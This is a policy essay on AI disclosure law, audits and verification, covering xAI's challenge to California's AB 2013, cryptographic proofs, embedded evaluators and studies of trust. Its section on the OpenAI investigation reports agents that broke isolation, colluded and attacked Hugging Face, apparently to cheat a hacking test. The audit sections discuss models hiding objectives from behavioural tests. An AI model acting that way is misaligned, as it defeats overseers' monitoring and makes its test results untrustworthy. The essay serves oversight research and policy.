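| Users' conversations | Personal data | Whether it trains on them, and how users can refuse |
| Bioweapons test questions | Misuse | Who ran the test, on which version, with how many attempts, and the result |
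| A way around the safeguards | Misuse, until it is fixed | When the developer found it and when it fixed it |

Commercial secrets also lose value with time. The data mix for a model that a developer retired three years ago is worth less than the mix for its current model, so a law could make redactions of commercial secrets expire unless the developer renews them with a new reason.

### xAI's case against California

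A federal appeals court is now considering how far a state can require AI developers to disclose information they withhold for commercial reasons. The case began on 29 December 2025, when xAI sued to block AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries, three days before it took effect. The complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

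One of xAI's arguments against California's AB 2013 is that the law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. The claim depends largely on whether xAI could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before the law was enacted, and Sokhansanj thinks this could strengthen xAI's claim.

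xAI also argues that the law is too vague, because it requires a "high-level summary" without saying how detailed the summary must be.

The claim that California is compelling xAI to speak has the widest consequences. The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, and the outcome may depend on which of three tests the court applies.

| Test | What the state must show | Who favours it here |
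|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a rule closely fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances | The district court, by most accounts |
| *Zauderer*, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements | That the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |

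In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win any of its claims. He accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But as Loring (2026) recounts in *When Courts Become the Regulator*, he found xAI's account "generalized" and "abstract", because it did not specify how its datasets differed from its competitors'. He also treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which has weaker protection. Loring says the judge used the *Zauderer* framework, while Popular AI and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* report that he applied intermediate scrutiny.

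xAI is in an awkward position, because to prove that it has a valuable secret it must describe the secret to someone. But courts can receive such evidence under seal, so this does not excuse a complaint made up of generalities. OpenAI and Anthropic had also published summaries without apparent difficulty. So has xAI, whose own summary names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. It is hard to see what secret it lost by doing so.

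On appeal, xAI said that California's only stated interest was "consumer curiosity" and that the judge had acknowledged this was not enough, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). xAI had made its broader argument in *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which urged the Supreme Court to review a decision upholding an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain their prices. xAI contends that speech is commercial only if it does no more than propose a sale, so a company that says nothing is not engaging in commercial speech. Otherwise, it warns, a state could make Hermès explain how it chooses who may buy a Birkin bag, or make Goldman Sachs disclose its junior bankers' hours.

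California replied in July that information which helps people choose between AI models is "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state added that xAI had still not identified a particular secret it would have to publish. LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, compares the summary to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute, a leading free-speech organisation, also sided with the state, and its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed standard when a law gives people accurate information about a product. In September xAI answered that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

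California's two main defences of AB 2013 are in tension. If a few vague paragraphs satisfy the law, companies lose no secrets, but consumers learn almost nothing that would help them choose. If the law requires enough detail to help consumers, some of that detail may also be useful to rivals. The state's best response is to emphasise facts that matter to customers but not to competitors, such as whether the data include personal information and when the developer collected them.

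At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at LASST, told Transformer that the courts would probably favour California. But a broad ruling for xAI under strict scrutiny could also endanger the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. A ruling on property or vagueness grounds would probably threaten them less.

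### What the climate ruling suggests

Nine days before the hearing, the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled on two California climate disclosure laws. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describe how a divided panel treated three kinds of reporting differently.

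| What companies had to report | The court's preliminary view | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Commercial speech; probably lawful | Dates and size of data collection; test results; past incidents |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and others they don't control | Not commercial speech; probably unlawful | How a data supplier obtained its data or paid its workers |
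| Climate-related financial risks and how the company would respond | Not commercial speech; probably unlawful | Forecasts of catastrophic risk |

The last column is an inference, since the case did not involve AI. On this reading, most of AB 2013 looks fairly safe because it covers a developer's own past conduct. The item on copyrighted material is a harder case because a developer that has crawled billions of pages may not know who owns them. The court objected to reporting other companies' emissions partly because the figures would often be estimates based on industry averages.

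The ruling may be a greater threat to the safety laws, which require developers to assess harms that have not yet happened. The court objected to making companies predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to making them express value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject. An assessment of whether a company's own model could help someone make a weapon is much closer to a product warning. Still, a cautious legislature would put facts and forecasts in separate sections and state that each remains in force if a court strikes down the other. The trial court must now decide whether California's emissions law can stand without the part on suppliers and customers. If it can't, the state could lose the whole law.

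Evidence also mattered to the ruling. The judges credited studies in which companies required to report their emissions cut them by about 7% to 8%. But they rejected California's argument that the law would prevent misleading advertising, because the record did not show that companies routinely misled people about the climate. California has no comparable figure for training data summaries. It can rely on another interest the court accepted, giving investors information that companies have and investors lack, but it would need to show that AI customers are in a similar position.

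The decision is provisional because the court decided only which side was likely to win, and a larger panel or the Supreme Court may still review it.

### Showing different people different amounts

A legislature can avoid much of this conflict with tiered disclosure, which gives regulators or vetted auditors more information than it gives the public. A trade secret disclosed to an official in confidence remains secret, so the developer has a weaker claim that the state has taken its property. For this reason, Sokhansanj uses the term safety valve for the redactions that California's safety law allows.

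For a hacking test, the tiers might look like this:

| Reader | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | What the test covers, the result, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place |
| The regulator | The full report, including the most serious failures and the reasons for each redaction |
| A vetted auditor | The questions, the logs and the model itself, on the developer's premises |

A drawback of this arrangement is that the public has to trust people whose work it can't inspect. If a regulator doesn't announce any problems, the public can't tell whether it looked hard and found none, lacked the staff to look, or found something and kept quiet. A regulator that holds every developer's secrets is also an attractive target for thieves.

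A regulator can partly make up for what the public cannot see by reporting on its own work. Suppose it receives 40 reports containing 200 redactions in a year, asks for more tests after 12 of the reports and rejects 30 of the redactions. It could publish those figures without revealing any secrets. If it had never rejected a redaction, it would need to explain why.

The American government's system for testing new models discloses almost nothing to the public. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The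 Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

In early November the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The risk of misuse can justify keeping the test questions secret, but not which agency runs the tests, which models it has examined or what kind of result would delay a release. Without those facts, a customer can't tell whether a newly released model did well, barely passed or was never tested. The secrecy also hurts a developer whose model did well, because the result can't reassure anyone.

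### Proving a claim without revealing the evidence

Cryptography offers a way to depend less on officials. A developer can prove certain facts about its data or its model while keeping both secret. The simplest tool is a commitment, which fixes what the developer used so that it can't change its story later. A commitment to a dataset works like this:

1. The developer adds a secret random number to each file and computes a hash of the result, the kind of digital fingerprint that signed pictures also use. The random number stops outsiders from guessing a file and checking whether its hash matches.
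2. It combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash is left.
3. It publishes that last hash, a string of 64 characters, before training begins.
4. If a court later asks about a certain file, the developer hands over the file, its random number and the few hashes needed to recompute the path to the published one.
5. The court's expert repeats the calculation. If the last hash matches, the file was in the committed dataset.

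For a billion files, the path needs only about 30 hashes, since 2<sup>30</sup> is just over a billion. The expert sees none of the other files. Proving that a file is absent takes a more elaborate method, and that method has trouble with near-copies. Resizing an illustrator's drawing changes its hash completely, so a developer could train on a smaller version and truthfully prove that the original file is absent.

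A commitment also doesn't prove that the developer trained its model on those files. To prove that, the developer needs a zero-knowledge proof of training, which shows that the developer did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs.

Training is an enormous series of additions and multiplications. In a typical proof, the developer records the result of each one and encodes the record as a polynomial, a formula like 3x² + 5x + 2 but with perhaps a million terms. If every step is correct, the polynomial satisfies a known equation for every value of x. If any step is wrong, the equation can hold for at most about a million values. After the developer commits to the record, the checker picks x at random from about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> possibilities, so a false record has about a 1 in 2 trillion chance of passing. Extra random numbers mask the record, so the checker learns nothing about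 the data from the developer's answer.

Such a proof is quick to check but very slow to produce. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) proved the training of an image model with 10 million parameters. Producing the proof took about 15 minutes for each training step, in which the model learned from 16 pictures, and checking it took 0.13 seconds. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days. A model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times larger and trains on vastly more data. Newer proof systems are probably faster, but they would need to be many orders of magnitude faster before a law could require such a proof for a frontier model.

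Proving which model produced a single answer is more practical. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) generated a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That is too slow for every conversation, but an auditor could use the method to spot-check that the model on sale is the one that was tested.

A secure enclave is much faster. It is a protected part of a chip that keeps its data encrypted in memory and signs a statement of which program it ran. A developer could run an auditor's test inside one, which would hide the model from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language model queries.

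An enclave's weakness is that everyone has to trust the chip. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix reported in *TEE.fail* (2025) that equipment costing under $1,000 could extract secret keys from enclaves on modern Intel and AMD servers. The attacker needs physical access to the machine. That reassures a bank that rents computers from a reputable company, but a developer under examination may own the machine and therefore have that access. A regulator could require the use of hardware housed by someone other than the developer.

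None of these methods can show that a developer obtained its data lawfully. Pirated novels can be hashed just as licensed ones can, and a model can be trained correctly on either. A developer could also have one model summarize pirated novels, then commit only to the summaries and prove that it trained a second model on them. The proof would be valid even though the novelists would still have a grievance. Someone has to examine contracts and question employees to find out how the developer obtained its data.

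### Outside confirmation without publication

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, reported that while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had unusually good reasons not to publish the details. They told the American government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

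The public didn't have to rely only on the companies' word. The American government had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that the agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat. Both companies have moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, which is further evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously.

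Tiered disclosure works better here than in the testing framework, because people know who confirmed the finding and what they concluded. But the British agency belongs to GCHQ, an intelligence service that also intercepts communications and might want some weaknesses to stay secret. Even with the agency's confirmation, a bank cannot tell from the announcement whether its own systems are at risk. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but the price of Bitcoin still fell sharply.

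A company could prove that it had broken an algorithm by solving a public challenge, such as forging a signature for a key that nobody holds. The method would stay secret, but everyone would learn which algorithm to attack. Secrecy may only delay others from finding the method. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues for careful disclosure, warned in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

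The companies could make their eventual account easier to trust by publishing a hash of their withheld papers now. When they release the papers, anyone could check that the text had not changed since December. This would be safe as long as the weaknesses do not affect the hash function. Some of the post-quantum standards that the companies say are unaffected rely on the same functions.

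## Having outsiders check what developers say

If a developer shows confidential information only to an auditor, everyone else has to rely on the auditor's word. How far they should trust it depends largely on who picked and paid the auditor, what the developer let the auditor examine, and whether the developer could edit the report. Readers can't learn any of this from a headline that a model "passed an independent audit."

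### How much access an audit needs

Auditors generally ask for white-box access, which lets them see a model's internal workings. Developers prefer to give black-box access, in which the auditor sends queries and sees only the outputs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) argue that both sides overlook the number of queries an auditor can make and the computing power available to analyse the answers.

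To measure what each resource contributes, the researchers trained a neural network, called a probe, to do three audit tasks in place of an auditor. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, starting with the output alone, then adding the model's numerical scores, and then its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. They also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, their measure of computing power.

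| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most | What helped little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the gap between a model's average results for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe | Seeing inside the model |
| Detect when a developer passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Seeing inside the model | A larger probe |
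| Tell whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Seeing one hidden layer | Seeing further layers; a larger probe |

Access matters little for measuring fairness because the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, while more access reduced it by only 1 to 3.

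The number of queries matters because of chance. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a bank's model approves men more often than women, and both approval rates are near 50%. With n queries for each group, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of a chance error, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n + 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

When an outcome occurs about half the time in each of two groups, the standard error of the measured gap between them is about 7 percentage points with 100 queries per group and 1.6 points with 2,000. If the true gap is 5 points, the smaller audit has only about an 11% chance of finding a statistically significant gap at the usual 5% level, while the larger one has about an 89% chance. A developer that limits its auditor to 200 queries in total could therefore truthfully announce that the audit found no significant gap, so an audit report should always give the smallest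 gap the test could reliably have detected.

In the second task, the imaginary developer faked its answers by reporting the model's response to a similar applicant who had received the opposite decision. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the probe would rate a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. When the probe could see only the decision, the rate was 50%, no better than a coin toss, however many queries it had. With access to all the hidden layers, the rate rose to just under 70% on average, because several layers of calculation are harder to fake than a yes or a no.

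For detecting lies, more transcripts could partly make up for a lack of access to a model's hidden layers. On the same kind of score, a probe with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers reached 90%. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92% with only 100 transcripts, and 98% with 3,000. For Mistral's model, one of the four, extra data could make up for the missing layers entirely. A developer that refuses to show its model's internals could therefore partly compensate by giving the auditor much more data.

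These exchange rates may not hold for a frontier model. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs each, and all four language models were open-weight. Most importantly, the researchers knew which replies were lies, because they trained the probe on models that had been told to deceive. An auditor looking for lies in a real product would not know this. When the researchers tried the probe on kinds of lie missing from its training data, its average score fell from 99% to 67%, and more training data often made it worse.

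The study still gives lawmakers a reason to set different access rules for different audits. A city checking a hiring tool for bias should insist on thousands of queries but may not need the model's internals. An auditor who suspects a developer of faking the model's answers needs those internals, or at least a way to confirm which model is answering, such as cryptographic proofs that the developer could attach to outputs.

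### Claims that testing cannot settle

A developer may want an auditor to confirm that its model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues without revealing it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no test of the model's behaviour can establish this, because a model that hides its objective whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model with no hidden objective. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents and found that many call for evidence of such properties but give outside auditors little beyond black-box access.

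Their argument is limited to cases where an auditor has to show that something is absent, which is difficult to do with behavioural tests. They accept that these tests are often adequate for measuring bias or a model's resistance to specified attacks, and for showing that a model has a dangerous ability. If a model writes working malware during an audit, the auditor doesn't need to look inside it to know that it can.

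A passed test can still provide evidence, even if it cannot verify that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and the tests would expose it 60% of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 4%. But if the model can recognise every test and behave well throughout, the chance stays at 10%. The regulator doesn't know which of these situations it is in, and this will become harder to tell as models get better at recognising tests.

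Seth and Sankarapu want laws to limit how much weight behavioural evidence can carry, and want developers to let auditors look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. Two studies offer some support for this. In one, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and challenged several teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send queries did not. In the other, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the drop to 67% that Goyal and colleagues found on unfamiliar lies is a serious concern, because a hidden objective in a new model is likely to be unfamiliar too. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. For now, auditors can report that they found no warning signs where they looked, but they should not certify that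 a model has no hidden problems.

Even a correct finding may soon describe a model that is no longer on sale. Developers often change a model's weights, instructions or filters without changing its name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o without renaming it, and the update made the model so eager to agree with users that the company withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, checked whether the identifying code that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers would solve this problem. They collected 69,600 observations of six models over two months and concluded that none of the models' names, even the dated ones that are supposed to stay fixed, referred to a stable enough configuration. An audit contract should therefore require the developer to keep a copy of what the auditor tested and to report later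 changes.

### The investigation at OpenAI

The best-documented outside check so far followed a breach in July 2026. OpenAI had put tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills in which many tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's safety law did not require OpenAI to report any of this.

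OpenAI investigated with advisers including the security company CrowdStrike. It also let in three outside researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about the terms of their access.

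The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, what reasoning they gave, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's suggestion, whether the test itself contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies.

That exclusion matters because OpenAI's most important admissions concern those subjects. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, and others reaching the internet without permission, as early as late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant what the team had seen was. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day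 before the breach if it had been running on these tests. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so the public has outside evidence about what the agents did but must rely on OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped them.

According to The Decoder, METR had already described what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need. The investigators at OpenAI had some of what METR described.

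| What a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which supplied about 5% of the agents, but not the internal research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
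| A search of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing; how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

OpenAI said it had cut off access to the main model after the incident, even for its own researchers. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could test whether the model would do the same again.

The researchers had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search. That response reflects well on the company, but the episode also shows that an auditor who has to leave on a fixed date may see only what the developer thought to provide.

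Six days was far too short for three people to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words, so they had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They made mistakes and were sometimes too charitable about what the attackers had done. METR saw no sign that the agents lied, but could not rule it out. A future agreement should let investigators use another company's model, though the developer may object to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

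OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The researchers paraphrased the rest and marked the paraphrases. They also negotiated a first-page statement that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Other auditors should negotiate a similar statement, because it helps readers judge whether the cuts affect the conclusions.

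METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for free. In a footnote, the researchers also say they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and the report is unflattering to OpenAI. Still, an investigator who needs the company's permission to return is less independent than an accident inspector with a legal right of entry.

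### Evaluators inside the company

After the breach, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and host embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares these evaluators to inspectors who work on site at nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants.

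Supporters of embedded evaluation argue that many risks depend on how a developer uses its models internally, which outsiders can't judge by querying the models. An embedded evaluator can ask an engineer why a monitor was switched off, or investigate something odd in a log. METR's trial at Anthropic in March, which exposed weaknesses in the company's monitoring, suggests that this works. An evaluator inside OpenAI in late May might have heard about the message board six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The arrangement is also more secure for developers because sensitive material can stay on their premises.

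The companies' main worry is that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes two precautions under discussion: having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both would protect secrets, but staff may speak less freely with a colleague watching, and an evaluator who knows only one company can't tell whether its practices are worse than everyone else's.

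The sharpest disagreement has been over what the evaluators may publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication in private negotiations. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the same story, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports and that OpenAI defended cuts made to protect confidential information.

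Companies have good reason to want confidential information kept out of evaluators' reports. An evaluator with an employee's access will see things unrelated to safety, such as the design of the next product, and a developer that can't stop these from being published will give less access. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a model became more deceptive after being trained with a new method, the method would be valuable to rivals, but the public would need to know something about it to understand the risk. A general right to remove confidential information would let the developer decide every such case in its own favour.

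Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would control the rest of the text and say whether each redaction affected the conclusions. A developer that refused a request for access would have to give the evaluator its reasons. The evaluator would publish a detailed report at least every three months and take serious unresolved problems to the company's board, or to the government if the board did nothing. These terms are better than those at OpenAI, but a developer could break them without penalty as long as the arrangement is voluntary. The contract should also be public, since outsiders can't otherwise tell whether an evaluator chose not to discuss a subject or had agreed not to.

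### Who chooses and pays

Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

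Accenture has a conflict of interest because Anthropic is paying it and the two were already business partners. In December 2025, they formed a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). If Accenture reported that Claude was unsafe, it would damage a product its own consultants' work depends on.

The choice has some merit. Evaluating a frontier developer continuously takes many skilled people, and few non-profit evaluators have them. A firm of Accenture's size could also survive losing one client more easily than a small specialist could. However, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

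The best evidence for pooled funding comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. Those auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the funding alone mattered. An inspector can also remeasure a factory's emissions more easily than recheck an AI company's safety practices. But the result is a good reason not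 to let developers choose their own auditors when a regulator could assign them.

Someone would still have to decide who is qualified, and people disagree about that too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some specialist evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. Government evaluators are not obviously neutral either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials at CAISI, the Commerce Department's supposedly independent centre for AI standards, to report informally to a White House office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating their own standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, but that would let the companies choose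 the people who choose the auditors. Assigning evaluators with different backers to the same developer would be safer than searching for one whom everybody trusts. If a safety group and a commercial firm independently found the same fault, readers could worry less about the motives of either.

### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, shows how an audit requirement can fail even when the audit is simple. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

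The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a low ratio as long as it publishes the ratio.

Very few employers seem to publish anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some did not use such tools and others could have decided that theirs were exempt. The city's rules cover a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for instance because its score outweighs every other factor. An employer can say that its recruiters are free to ignore the score, and outsiders can't tell whether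 they ever do. An employer whose tool did badly in an audit has the strongest reason to decide that the tool is exempt.

The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

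For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in these audits. They concluded that the law had also failed to define an independent auditor clearly. As a result, the auditors, the tools' makers and the employers had to work out for themselves what an audit required.

### The Illinois audits

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. It avoids New York City's worst mistake because its thresholds for computing power and revenue are numerical, so a developer can't easily argue that the law does not apply to it. So few developers meet the thresholds that an official could contact each one and ask for its audit.

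Illinois is more likely to get audits that are on time but examine too little. The law, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires a developer to "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance, so the company picks and pays its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. A year is also a long gap between audits. A developer may release several models in that time, and the July breach took three days to go from the first message on the agents' main message board to the attack on Hugging Face.

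A developer that promises less in its framework will also find the audit easier to pass. Suppose the law had already applied to OpenAI in July. If its framework had promised to monitor every internal test, the auditor could have reported a clear breach, because the monitors were not running on ExploitGym. Without that promise, OpenAI could have left the monitors off and still passed.

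## Testing whether disclosure raises trust

Even a disclosure that an honest auditor has checked may lower people's trust in AI. Suppose a tax office runs a chatbot that tells people whether they can deduct an expense. The office could disclose that the answers come from an AI system instead of a tax officer. It could also disclose how the system works, such as which rule it applied or how often it is right. Researchers have tested both kinds of disclosure, and people often merge the results even though the effects are mostly opposite. People tend to trust someone less after learning that they used AI, but tend to trust a system more after learning why it reached a decision.

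### How researchers measure trust

Researchers can't observe trust directly, so most use questionnaires that ask people about their own attitudes. Some measure reliance, meaning whether people follow a system's advice. Others ask whether people would use, pay for or subscribe to a product.

These measures can give different results because each depends on more than trust. A taxpayer who distrusts the chatbot may still follow its advice because the telephone queue is two hours long, and another who trusts it completely may never use it because she has an accountant.

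In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues compared several measures of trust. Forty people read short news articles that ChatGPT had largely written or lightly edited. In the first session, the articles carried no disclosure. In the next two, one group saw a single line about the use of AI, and the other saw a paragraph that described what the AI had done, said a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Readers rated how fair, unbiased and accurate each article was, could spend a token to see its source, and decided whether they would subscribe to the outlet. The researchers left out six people who had missed a disclosure.

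| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the articles, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in the outlet, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Sources checked per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The ratings barely moved, but the share of readers willing to subscribe fell by almost half with the detailed disclosure. Readers also checked more sources, which researchers often treat as a sign of distrust. In interviews, though, 22 people said they had checked a source out of interest in the topic, while 19 mentioned trust.

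Twenty-two of the 34 readers preferred the detailed disclosure, even though it produced the lowest scores. Asking people what they want to know is therefore a poor way to learn what will make them trust a publisher. The publisher may still owe them the information, though. ChatGPT had also been used on the articles without a disclosure, so the readers who chose to subscribe after the first session knew less about what they were paying for.

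The results are only suggestive. Everyone read the articles without disclosures first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the change. The comparison between one-line and full-paragraph disclosures avoids that problem, but the groups had only 16 and 18 people.

### When people learn that someone used AI

The best-known evidence comes from Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, who ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, typically comparing someone who disclosed using AI for a task with someone who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that disclosure lowered trust in every experiment. Trust was 16% lower among students whose professor used AI for grading, 18% lower among investors when a firm's advertisements disclosed AI use, and 20% lower among clients of a graphic designer. These percentages are presumably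 differences in average trust ratings, not the share of people who lost trust.

Trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its work. It also fell among people who used AI often. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews research on labels, reports that the drop occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

Schilke and Reimann found that people lost more trust when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. That gives people a reason to disclose only if they expect to be caught. Suppose a graphic designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by disclosing AI use and 40% if someone else revealed it. The 40% is a guess, since Ober gives no figure for exposure. On average, the designer would keep more trust by staying silent unless the chance of exposure was above 50%. If a law requires disclosure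 but nobody enforces it, honest designers lose trust that dishonest ones usually keep.

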